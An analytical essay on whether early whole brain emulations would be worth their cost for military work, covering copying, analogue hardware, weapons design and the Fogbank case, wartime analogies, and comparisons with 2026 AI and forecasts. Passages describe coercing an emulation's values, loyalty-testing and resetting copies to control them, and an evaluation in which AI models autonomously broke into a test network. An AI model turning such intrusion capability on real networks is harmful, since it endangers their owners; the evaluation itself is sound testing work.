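Emma's owners solve this problem by frightening or distressing her whenever she has an unwelcome thought, and by automatically adjusting her neurons until she sincerely holds the values they want. But one stage of this takes about ten million years of her experience, which she goes through in less than two calendar years. Even 50 early emulations running at human speed would accumulate only 100 years of experience between them in two years. That leaves little time for trial and error, so the state would probably have to rely on more ordinary ways of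 winning loyalty.

A military program could begin by choosing suitable people to scan. Someone already dying would give up much less by being scanned, and someone who had spent a career in secret work would know what the restrictions were like. The best candidates would also believe in the purpose of the work. The Israeli soldiers whose reaction times held steady had completed about 16 months of demanding training, which may have helped, though the study had no untrained group for comparison. Selection has limits, because damage or drift in the emulation could change the traits that made the person suitable.

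The state could also give the emulation a decent life, with a convincing home, time off, honest information about its situation and the right to ask for a pause. Most of this would be cheap compared with the chips. Human company would be harder to provide if the emulation ran slowly, because programmers could slow its simulated home to match but not the people it knew. At a tenth of human speed, its daughter would age 40 years while it experienced four years of service. The two could exchange letters, but a slow emulation might be easier to keep content if the original person had few close relatives or had outlived them.

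## What is lost if an emulation cannot be reliably copied?

If an emulation could be copied reliably, a state that had won over one emulated expert could have fifty willing experts, each starting with the same skills and loyalty.

### What copying contributes

Copying spreads fixed costs over many workers. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Robin Hanson said that in a competitive market, an emulated worker's wage would fall to the rent for its computer, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it took to get two good emulations to compete for the job. If a generic emulation needs four years of training at human speed, and the rent is $350 million a year (the base case at $2 per chip-hour), training costs $1.4 billion, or $28 million each for fifty copies. A state that had to train fifty emulations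 separately would pay $70 billion.

Copying also makes accidents and mistakes less serious. If a fire destroys the computer, staff can load a stored copy onto another one. They can test a new update rule on a duplicate and delete the duplicate if it becomes psychotic, or restore a deteriorated emulation to an earlier, healthier state. Most of these uses need only a snapshot and one working machine.

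| Use of copying | Needs a snapshot? | Needs several machines at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Share the cost of a scan and training among many workers | Yes | Yes |
| Replace an emulation after an accident | Yes | No, only a replacement machine |
| Try a risky change and undo it if it fails | Yes | No |
| Return to an earlier, healthier state | Yes | No |
| Compare many training methods | Yes | No, but it is very slow on one |

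### What Hanson and Shulman build on it

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) attributes the "most dramatic consequences" of emulation to copying. Its example is an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the new copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Even a few such lawyers would keep copying themselves until wages in contract law fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. Many of the world's contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. The copies would need no upbringing or training, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories could build computers and investors would pay for them. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends the argument to a whole economy, which might double every few weeks, with most wages going to copies of about 1,000 people.

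Very little of this works without copying. Every new worker would require another volunteer and another scan, so copies of a single lawyer could not flood the market. Hanson's predictions about individual emulations, such as that they could run at different speeds and work in virtual offices, don't depend on copying.

In 1994 Hanson saw "no clear military implications" of copying beyond the speed of the change and the general risks that come with it. Soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, and their commanders would lose only equipment if they were destroyed, but he regarded this as another case of labour getting cheaper. Without backups, commanders would also lose the soldier's skill and experience, and they might be reluctant to risk an emulation anywhere near the enemy.

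*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) draws strong military conclusions from the ability to copy emulations. A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related emulations that will accept deletion to further the group's aims. Its owners could save an emulation at its most alert and restore that state for each short task, which might multiply its output several times. They could train thousands or millions of copies differently, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. They could also test copies of one saved emulation for loyalty, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. They could then staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force from that same saved state, and replace each copy before its values had time to drift. Shulman also suggests that rival states could let joint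 teams of copies inspect their territory under a treaty, because resetting the inspectors would erase any secrets they had learned.

All of these schemes need snapshots. Without them, testers would have to stage a false betrayal in front of the only emulation they had, and it would remember the trick. With snapshots but only one machine, they could still restore the emulation's best state and repeat loyalty tests, but they couldn't run enough copies at once to staff an army.

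In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that copies sent to different jobs will adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. So an organisation that keeps returning to a single template would innovate less, and the template that does best on average might be worse at each job than a specialist. This is a serious problem for codebreaking, where much of the skill comes from weeks spent on one cipher. Hanson also doubts that shared values guarantee coordination, since minds that want the same thing can still work together badly. That objection applies mainly to Shulman's larger claims about whole societies. He accepts that copies of one well-trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, which may be all that a team of fifty needs.

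Shulman's larger experiments would be too expensive at first, even if emulations could be copied perfectly. Trying 1,000 versions of a one-month course would take 83 years of emulation time and cost $29 billion in the base case.

### Why might an emulation not copy?

Ordinary programs copy well because chips of the same type share an instruction set, a list of basic operations that each chip can perform. A program is a sequence of those operations, so any chip that can perform them can run it, despite small differences in the chips' circuits. An emulation on 20,000 ordinary digital chips would copy well for the same reason.

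Its size would not be much of an obstacle. Sending 3 petabytes over a single 400-gigabit link would take about 17 hours:

(3 × 10^15 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (4 × 10^11 bits per second) = 60,000 seconds

If the emulation had to stop while the data moved, the idle chips would cost about $1 million at recent rents. A data centre could use 100 links at once and finish the copy in ten minutes. Even the 1,000 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for level 6 would take a little over two days on 100 links. Communication between chips slows a running emulation because signals cross at every step, but copying moves each value only once.

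Staff would also need to record the state of every chip at the same moment of simulated time. The chips in a large simulation already wait for one another at each step, so the software could pause them all between two steps and save everything, including signals still travelling between neurons. The emulation wouldn't notice the pause, because its simulated time would stop too. This is an ordinary engineering problem, though programmers could get it wrong.

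Analogue hardware could be a much more serious obstacle. An analogue chip may store the strength of a connection as a physical quantity, such as how easily a tiny component conducts electricity, and use the physics of the circuit to do arithmetic. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this could be far more efficient than imitating the same process digitally. But no two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and a network that learns on one adapts to its peculiarities. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton named this "mortal computation". In his definition, which Kleiner (2024) quotes in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, the learned values are useful only on one particular piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". *Mortal Computation* (2023) says that the system's behaviour and quirks would be lost along with its knowledge.

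Existing analogue devices are already hard to copy reliably. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) report in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that the components vary and are hard to set precisely, so engineers can't just train a network once and copy its values to another device. They have to train it, or at least adjust it, on the machine that will run it. The values may then drift and need further adjustment. Engineers can check a network that labels pictures by testing it on pictures whose labels they know. They would have no such known answers for an emulation that had been learning for a year, and staff might not be able to tell whether a change in its values came from drift or from learning.

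The first emulations will probably be reliably copyable. The largest brain simulations so far have run on digital machines, and Hanson expects emulations to do the same. In 1994 he also assumed that builders would add wiring so that a brain's state could be cheaply "read out" and "written in", which suggests that hardware designers should plan for copying. The main reason to choose analogue chips would be to save energy and money. A government might therefore have to choose between expensive emulations that it could copy and cheaper ones that it couldn't.

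Even an analogue emulation would start from a digital scan. If the state kept the scan, engineers could load it onto a second machine and adjust that machine separately. The second emulation would have the original person's memories but nothing that the first had learned. For an emulated weapons designer, that would preserve most of what the state had paid for, but a generic emulation would lose all its training.

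Even accurate copies would diverge as their experiences differed, and chaos could magnify a tiny difference in rounding. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that a network of only three neurons can behave chaotically. Both copies might remain good at their jobs, but a loyalty test that one passed in January would be weaker evidence about the other by June.

A state might also prevent copying deliberately. Hanson imagines emulations so afraid of thieves that they live in bodies with "skulls" that self-destruct when anyone breaks in. An armed force could instead encrypt the emulation and keep the only key in one building, but a fire there would make every backup useless. A second key at another secure site would reduce that danger but give thieves another target. Some volunteers might agree to a scan only if the state promised never to run more than one copy. The state could later remove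 a lock or renegotiate a promise, but it could do little about an analogue chip that nobody could duplicate.

### When the state can copy but cannot pay

A state that can copy its emulation but can afford only one machine will at first look much like a state that can't copy, since each has one emulation at work. But the first state also has snapshots, which are cheap to keep. At the storage prices assumed earlier for brain images, the hardware to hold 3 petabytes would cost between $30,000 and $150,000.

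A state that can copy its emulation can start more copies as computing gets cheaper. If the rent for a given amount of computing halved every two years, fifty copies would cost as much after about 11 years as one does now. A state with an uncopyable emulation could use the lower prices only to run its one emulation more cheaply or faster. To get a second worker, it would have to go back to the scan, if that was still usable, or find another volunteer.

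### One emulation or fifty

If a scan costs $30 billion and an emulation costs $350 million a year to run, a single emulation would have to run for about 86 years before its total running costs equaled the cost of the scan. The combined running costs of fifty copies would equal it in about 21 months.

The table compares costs over ten years, with each emulation working at human speed for 2,920 accepted hours a year. Nobody can duplicate the single emulation, even from the scan. Each of the fifty separately adjusted machines is assumed to have the same rent plus an extra cost of $1 billion.

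| Arrangement | Scanning and adjustment | Rent | Cost of an accepted hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation that nobody can copy | $30 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.15 million |
| Fifty copies | $30 billion | $175 billion | $140,000 |
| Fifty machines adjusted separately from one scan | $80 billion | $175 billion | $175,000 |
| Fifty people scanned separately | $1.5 trillion | $175 billion | $1.15 million |

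Most of the saving from copying comes from sharing the scan, so a state could get much of the benefit even if it had to adjust every machine separately. The saving would shrink as scans became cheaper. If a scan cost $1 billion, an hour of work would cost $154,000 with a single emulation and $121,000 with fifty copies. Copying therefore saves the most per hour at the beginning, when a state can least afford many copies.

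The single emulation would also be risky to own. If it had a 5% chance each year of being lost to fire, sabotage or a fault, the chance of losing it within ten years would be 40%. The expected loss in the first year would be $1.5 billion, more than four times the rent, so the state would have good reason to spend heavily on guards and spare parts.

Fifty copies would be cheaper per hour, but the total cost would be about six times higher, at $205 billion, and the state would need enough work for all of them. A job of 1,000 accepted hours takes one emulation about four months. If staff could divide it equally, fifty copies would finish in two and a half days. But if half the job had to be done in sequence, the copies would still take about two months.

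Copies would also share the original's blind spots. If one codebreaker tends to overlook a kind of pattern, 49 copies are likely to overlook it, so their agreement would prove very little. Hanson likewise expects large families of copies to do worse in trades that depend on creativity. The state could get more variety by scanning five people and running ten copies of each, but this would raise the cost of an accepted hour from $140,000 to about $223,000.

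## Which military tasks could justify the price first?

A state that could afford only one emulation would have to give it a job that one worker could do. The best choice would be work that can wait, whose mistakes people can catch, and whose results are worth well over $100,000 an hour.

The table rates how well six tasks would tolerate the defects of an early emulation. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

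| Task | Delay | Error | High cost | A single uncopyable worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | High | Medium | High | High |
| Codebreaking | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| War planning | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Intelligence analysis | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Predicting a foreign leader | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Command in battle | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Weapons design comes first because it is already slow and expensive. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, gives an estimate of $3.1 billion for refurbishing one type of submarine warhead, the W76. A year's rent for one emulation in the base case would be about a sixth of that. Design teams are also used to bad ideas. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* quotes a designer at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, who guessed that one proposal in twenty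 reached a full nuclear test. The tolerance for error is only medium because a mistake that reviewers miss may stay hidden until somebody fires the weapon.

Codebreaking tolerates error best, because a wrong key produces gibberish and so is easy to spot. Delay matters more for some results than for others. An intercepted order to attack at dawn is worthless the next day, but a weakness in the cipher itself may stay useful for years. One good codebreaker can find such a weakness, but can't read thousands of messages a day. Ordinary computers do much of the work far more cheaply.

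War planners often have years to prepare, and one mind can produce the central idea of a plan. But war games catch only some of a plan's faults. German staff officers spent years planning a quick victory over France, and learned in 1914 that their armies could not carry out the plans. Intelligence analysis has a similar problem, because an analyst can be wrong and convincing for a long time. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles, and kept to this view almost until the attack began. Analysts also have to read enormous amounts of material, most of it of little value, so a single worker at $177,000 an hour would be a poor choice.

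Command in battle would be the last task to justify the price, because none of the emulation's defects would be acceptable there. A late order may be worse than no order, and nobody can take back a wrong one. A commander must not repeat the mistake of the exhausted artillery teams, who fired on a hospital without questioning it. The state would have to run the emulation throughout peacetime to keep it ready, although every army already trains more officers for command than it needs. An emulated commander would also depend on a data centre far from the fighting, and an enemy could leave the army without its general by cutting the link.

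### Predicting a particular leader

Emulating the president of a hostile state might be worth billions of dollars to a government, which could stage a crisis in a simulated office and see whether the emulation ordered an attack.

The first obstacle to emulating a president is scanning his brain. A destructive scan would kill him, and his successor would take office. The finest MRI scans of living brains show details of about a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times too coarse to trace single connections. Light microscopes can resolve finer details in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre.

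Even a perfect scan of a living president would show only how he tends to decide, so the government would have to restore the same snapshot and run the crisis many times. Without snapshots, it would get only one clean run. If the emulation attacked in 70 of 100 runs, its true rate of attack would probably lie between 60% and 80%. In the base case, 100 runs of a week-long crisis would cost about $1 billion and take almost two years on one set of chips.

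More runs would reduce the error due to chance but would not correct a faulty emulation or a badly staged crisis. The real president would also hear from advisers whom nobody had scanned and would know about events since the scan. Prediction ranks above command because a government could treat the result as one opinion among several, although obtaining it would be expensive.

An emulation of a dead adviser to the president would be easier to obtain. It might remember how the president had behaved in earlier crises and what he feared. The government would then be paying for knowledge that would otherwise have been lost when the adviser died. Some scientists also have knowledge that would be lost when they die, and a state needs some of it much more.

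### Keeping an expert's unwritten knowledge

People learn some skills by doing the work and cannot fully write them down. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. Nuclear weapons design is probably the best-studied military example, because Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers about it.

By the late 1980s, nuclear weapon designers used computer programs with up to a million lines of code. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25% of it. They used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. One tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By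 one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers at the time, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so a designer who was 35 then is now about 69. Younger designers can study the old results and talk to the people who produced them, but they have never seen their own predictions fail in a real test. Nobody will have that experience once the last of the older designers die. An emulation of one of them could keep giving advice for decades, and the state could store it as a snapshot between consultations.

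Some of the work would suit even a frozen emulation. When a warhead part gets scratched in the factory, a designer is asked to decide whether the scratch matters. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. If each took an hour, a frozen emulation restarted for every request could answer 200 a month for about $12 million. That would make no sense while living designers could do it, but a state might pay if it would otherwise have to throw away parts or doubt its warheads.

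However, one expert may not hold enough of the knowledge. More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. When Britain began its own bomb in 1947, they helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. Britain still needed five years, longer than the original project, and by 1952 had more than 1,000 people on weapons work alone. None of the returning scientists knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Some of the delay had other causes, such as the time Britain needed to produce plutonium. Even so, an emulation of any one of these scientists would have known less than the group did.

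Designers in the laboratories also rely on each other's judgement. Younger designers take their results to older colleagues, and every design goes through intensive review before production. A lone emulation would have no colleagues of its own generation to correct it. Some of the skill also depends on people's hands and eyes. In one bonding process for a cruise missile warhead, engineers found no instrument as good as the human eye at noticing when a metal surface turned shiny and then slightly hazy. An emulated technician with a poor simulated or robotic body might remember what to look for but be unable to see it.

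The designers may have exaggerated how much their judgement mattered. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and MacKenzie acknowledges that this gave them a motive. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. By 1967 they had a credible design on paper.

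The experiment is consistent with MacKenzie's main evidence that most of the difficulty lies in building the bomb. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still took four years to make a copy. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, said the information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed for a bomb and obtained relevant computer programs, but by 1991 it did not have enough skilled people or a finished design.

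Crude bombs also leave more room for mistakes than modern ones. American designers spent decades making warheads smaller and lighter, which brought some designs close to the point where a slight change could make them fail. An emulated designer would therefore be worth more to a state maintaining an advanced arsenal than to one seeking its first bomb.

### Would it have saved Fogbank?

The usual example of lost knowledge in the American arsenal is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead. Production stopped in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme that needed more of it. The agency had few records of how Fogbank was made, almost all the experienced staff had left, and workers had dismantled the main factory.

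The NNSA built a new factory, but in March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. According to GAO, the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

An emulation of one of the original workers might not have known the answer. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports, citing a Los Alamos journal, that the new process made a purer material than the old one, and that the warhead needed the impurity. The original workers had never documented or controlled the impurity, and apparently did not know it mattered. But they had run into similar production failures. An emulation that remembered those failures might have saved the new team some time, but the team would still have had to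 find the cause by experiment.

Besides lost expertise, GAO blames an unrealistic construction schedule, a dispute over safety rules, and the NNSA's failure to make full use of a small surviving pilot plant. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe but agreed that retirements had made the work harder. In a separate commentary, the Center argued that poor planning and management had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff.

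The cost of the delay, $69 million, also limits what an emulation would have been worth. The full amount would pay for about 390 accepted hours in the base case, or nearly ten working weeks, which might have been enough to question a worker thoroughly. But $69 million would not have covered a scan costing billions of dollars, so preserving a worker like this makes sense only if scans become cheap or the state has already paid for most of the work.

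### Records, apprentices and retired staff

Records are the cheapest way to keep knowledge, and Fogbank shows both their value and their limits. The new team failed at first to rebuild the process from old documents, but succeeded within a few years without a brain emulation.

Better records and better ways of searching them would have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory has millions of weapons documents, and *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes an AI tool that makes classified ones searchable. Laboratory staff say that today's weapons developers depend on this historical data. The laboratory has also run OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers for stockpile research since 2025 (ExchangeMonitor, *Los Alamos launches OpenAI models on Venado supercomputer*, 2025).

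Apprentices can learn much of what documents leave out. Universities can't teach most of it because only people with security clearances may learn it, as *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026) explains. If an apprentice costs $200 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, ten years of training cost $4 million. One year's rent for an emulation would therefore pay to train about 129 designers, more than the United States ever had at one time. Even if half proved unsuitable, the state would have a community of designers who could check one another's work, without having to develop emulation first.

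Retired staff are even cheaper. A laboratory can pay them to answer questions, watch a production run or work alongside a new designer for a few months. They can also point out errors in the documents.

None of this works once the experts are dead and have left no apprentices. That could happen if a state had closed a programme for decades, or if the programme had always depended on a few people. Experts could also be killed, as several Iranian nuclear scientists have been since 2010. A government that feared such attacks might arrange to preserve its experts' brains, but a bomb or bullet could destroy the tissue. If an expert had learned mainly from nuclear tests, an apprentice might need new tests to learn the same things.

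A single expensive emulation is therefore a good choice only in the rare case where one person held most of some very important knowledge and the state failed to pass it on by ordinary means. Hiring apprentices twenty years earlier would usually have cost less.

Stored experts could also complicate disarmament. MacKenzie argues that if the world gave up nuclear weapons for long enough, the loss of tacit knowledge would slow rebuilding them and perhaps give inspectors time to notice. Snapshots of a few dozen designers and technicians could remove some of that delay, and they would be much easier to hide than a laboratory.

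### What a state could gain before any emulation works

A programme that never produced a working emulation might still produce something useful. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a complete list of a brain's parts to the databases that allowed biologists to study whole genomes. Scientists could search the list for the causes of disorders or the effects of head injuries. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect partial results to help engineers connect brains to machines and build brain-like computers that recognise patterns. An armed force might gain more from a sensor that recognised submarines on very little power than from a slow emulation of a sonar analyst.

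The largest benefit might be to AI. Developers could borrow the brain's update rules long before anyone had scanned a whole human brain, and even an inexact copy of a rule would be useful if it let a program learn from fewer examples. The emulation team might also use machine learning to fill gaps in its data, keeping whatever made the model perform better. This would make the model more capable without making it more like a human. Such discoveries would be hard to keep secret because the work would need many specialists for many years.

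However, neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI. It did provide some early ideas. The first artificial neurons were simplified models of real ones, and studies of the visual cortex of cats helped inspire an important type of image-recognition network. But the design behind most language models came from machine translation research, and much of the progress since then has come from larger models, more data and more computing power. One rough estimate is that $100 million spent on brain emulation now would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner.

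That is a good reason to doubt that a small programme would transform AI. It is weaker evidence about a complete set of update rules, because nobody has ever had one to try. A wiring map alone would probably help AI less, because it would show what a brain had learned but not how it learned. A state that wanted the benefits to AI should therefore fund experiments on learning before paying for a human scan. If those experiments succeeded, better AI might remove much of the reason to finish the emulation.

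### Three wartime technologies

The ratings are based on the assumption that an expensive, imperfect machine can be worth its price if it does the right job. Three technologies of the Second World War show how much the results can vary.

Tommy Flowers and his team at the British Post Office built Colossus, an electronic computer, for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. The first machine took about eleven months to build and contained some 1,600 valves, the fragile glass components that came before transistors. Many people doubted that so many could work together reliably. Colossus could do very little except help find the settings of one German cipher machine, the Lorenz, but it read 5,000 characters a second. By the end of the war Bletchley Park had ten machines, which had helped its staff decrypt about 63 million characters of high-level German messages. Colossus did only part of each decryption,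 and people finished the rest by hand and could see whether the result was German.

This supports the high rating for error in codebreaking, but it is less encouraging about delay. Colossus was worth its price because it was much faster than people, whereas an early emulation would probably be no faster and might be much slower. A closer parallel is the work of Bill Tutte, a young mathematician who did the most to deduce how the Lorenz machine worked, although nobody at Bletchley Park had seen one. That took a few months, and the result stayed useful for the rest of the war. An emulation at human speed could have been very valuable doing the same work. At a tenth of that speed, the work would have taken years, and Flowers could not have designed Colossus until it was finished.

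The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. By a common estimate, Germany spent about two billion Reichsmarks on it, or half a billion dollars at the time. The army launched more than 3,000 from September 1944, at roughly $160,000 each. Nobody could shoot one down, but it often missed by kilometres, so it was useless against anything smaller than a city. Each carried about a tonne of explosive, so all of them together delivered less than the Royal Air Force dropped on Dortmund in one day in March 1945. They killed thousands of people, mostly in and around London and Antwerp, but had almost no effect on the course of the war. By most estimates, even more prisoners died in the forced labour that produced them.

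British radar was crude as well, but it was cheap and early. Robert Watson-Watt's team first detected an aircraft by radio in February 1935, and by the end of the year the government had approved £60,000 for five stations. The stations could detect aircraft only out to sea, often missed low-flying ones, and gave poor estimates of height. Watson-Watt argued for giving the forces the third-best system, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. By the summer of 1940 about twenty stations covered the coast. Their operators telephoned reports to a central room, where staff compared them and corrected errors before controllers sent up fighters.

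In both British cases, the machine supplied one piece of information that people could check and use at once. Nobody could correct a V-2 after launch, and each attack used up another missile. That difference favours using early emulations for codebreaking and design over command. Watson-Watt's argument gives early emulations only limited support, because he accepted errors to save time, while the owners of a slow emulation would accept delay and perhaps errors as well.

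Three famous cases from one war can't prove a rule, especially when we already know how they ended. Before radar, Britain built large concrete mirrors on the coast to focus the sound of approaching aircraft. They too were crude, did one narrow job, gave results that people could check, and were ready years before the war. But aircraft became so fast that the mirrors gave only a few minutes' warning, and Britain abandoned them once radar worked. A fair test would start with every expensive and imperfect military project of the period, describe each using only what its backers knew when they funded it, and count how many succeeded.

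Whether a weapon was worth its price also depends on when one judges it. In 1945 the V-2 was a costly failure for Germany. Within fifteen years both the United States and the Soviet Union had built long-range missiles in programmes that began by studying and copying it. The Americans captured tonnes of documents and parts for about 100 missiles. They also brought over Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his engineers, because they wanted the people who knew how to make the missiles work.

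## Why use an emulation rather than a person or an AI system?

In 1945 the United States could get Wernher von Braun's expertise only by employing him. A state that could emulate an engineer like him could also hire living engineers or give the work to AI, and both are already far cheaper than an early emulation is likely to be.

### What would the same money buy?

The 2026 LessWrong analysis behind the base case assumes that a senior specialist costs about $200 an hour. At recent chip rents, an accepted hour of an emulation's work costs $177,000, or 885 times as much. The analysis gives a ratio of 40 to 200 because it uses a lower chip rent, counts every hour the emulation runs as work, and allows for emulations that run at up to five times human speed.

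It also assumes that one copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. The table shows what $517 million, a year's rent for the emulation, would buy in each case.

| Worker | Cost per hour | Hours of work for $517 million |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation (base case) | $177,000 | 2,920 |
| Senior specialist | $200 | 2.6 million |
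| One copy of a leading AI model | $24–$47 in chip rent | 11–22 million |

These comparisons are rough because an hour of work is not equivalent from row to row. A copy of an AI model can serve many users at once and write much faster than a person, but it may fail at a task that a specialist would find easy. Future models may also need more chips, and if each copy needed 100, the emulation's hardware would run only 200 copies. The table leaves out the cost of developing both the AI and the emulation, and AI companies can spread their development costs over a billion users. A state also can't always hire the specialist it wants for $200 an hour, or at all.

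Comparing finished work avoids some of these problems. For an AI system, a 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for, and costs less than ten cents at the prices in the LessWrong analysis. Even if the AI generated a hundred times as much text while working out what to write, the memo would cost less than $10. An emulation that took three accepted hours to write the same memo would cost $531,000.

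The emulation's owners might reduce its cost by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to copy its responses. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match the brain's abilities. About 15 H100s could do that much arithmetic for $44 an hour. But nobody knows whether distillation would preserve how a person thinks over months, and producing the training data might require running the full emulation for years. The result would also be an AI trained to imitate somebody, so like the language model trained on a diary, it might fail in situations its training data didn't cover.

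### What AI could do by late 2026

An emulation would have to compete with the AI of its own time, and the AI of 2026 can already do some of the work a state might want from one. Pure mathematics seemed to suit a slow emulation because it has no deadlines. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had within weeks found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA encryption.

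AI can also break into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and median cost of $168. In the base case, $168 would buy about 3.4 seconds of an emulation's accepted work. A real military network might be harder to enter, because the test had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

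The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for three years, it would reach about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 working years, compared with the ten years or so it takes to train an American weapons designer.

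The trend may not continue, and METR's tasks may be easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

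AI is much weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find judgement harder to train than coding or mathematics, because a computer can't automatically reward good answers.

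Codebreaking suits an error-prone emulation because its answers are easy to check. This also makes it easier to train AI for the work. War planning and intelligence analysis are harder for AI, but a state could not easily catch an impaired emulation's mistakes in these jobs. To do them better than AI, the emulation would have to keep the original person's good judgement, which is difficult to test.

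### Which is likely to come first?

The main argument against emulations having much military value is that more capable AI will exist first. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, but he thinks it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Most forecasts for AI that can do the same work are earlier.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found a wider range of dates. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s for AI that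 can do most economically valuable work. A 2023 survey of AI experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

Emulations would therefore arrive at about the same time as such AI only if the experts in the 2023 survey and Schons's optimistic estimate for emulation were both right. The survey is also out of date, since it predates the results described above and its median forecast was 13 years earlier than that of a survey one year before.

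The two dates are also linked, because Schons's cost estimates depend on AI software taking over nearly all the correction of brain maps. If AI progress stalled for technical reasons, emulation might take longer too.

Emulations would still have a market after AI surpassed them if AI remained expensive or could not do some tasks. According to the LessWrong analysis, this is unlikely because the brain did not evolve to run efficiently on computer chips. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's slow chemistry and its control of the body as well as the parts that solve equations, while engineers designing an AI can leave out the chemistry and body control.

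### Could advanced AI build emulations quickly?

AI might make emulations arrive sooner by designing the experiments, writing the simulation software and tracing the neurons, but it would still need to handle brain tissue. The LessWrong analysis estimates that superhuman AI would need at least about a year, and could finish in six months only if almost everything worked the first time.

The AI would first have to learn how neurons change with experience. Unless it could work this out by simulating molecules, it would need to experiment on neurons grown in dishes, and each batch would take one to three months to mature. It would then have to scan at least one mouse brain and build and test an emulation of it. Each round of building and testing would take around two months, even on an optimistic schedule.

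Scanning a person would make sense only after that. Preserving the brain and preparing it chemically would take several weeks. In the fastest method the analysis considers, machines would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, then soak each in gel and swell it twice, which takes about two days. The blocks would then be stained and imaged, with one microscope taking nearly five days per block. Finishing in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers or equivalent robots, but factories now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Finishing in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes, and more equipment would not shorten the chemical steps.

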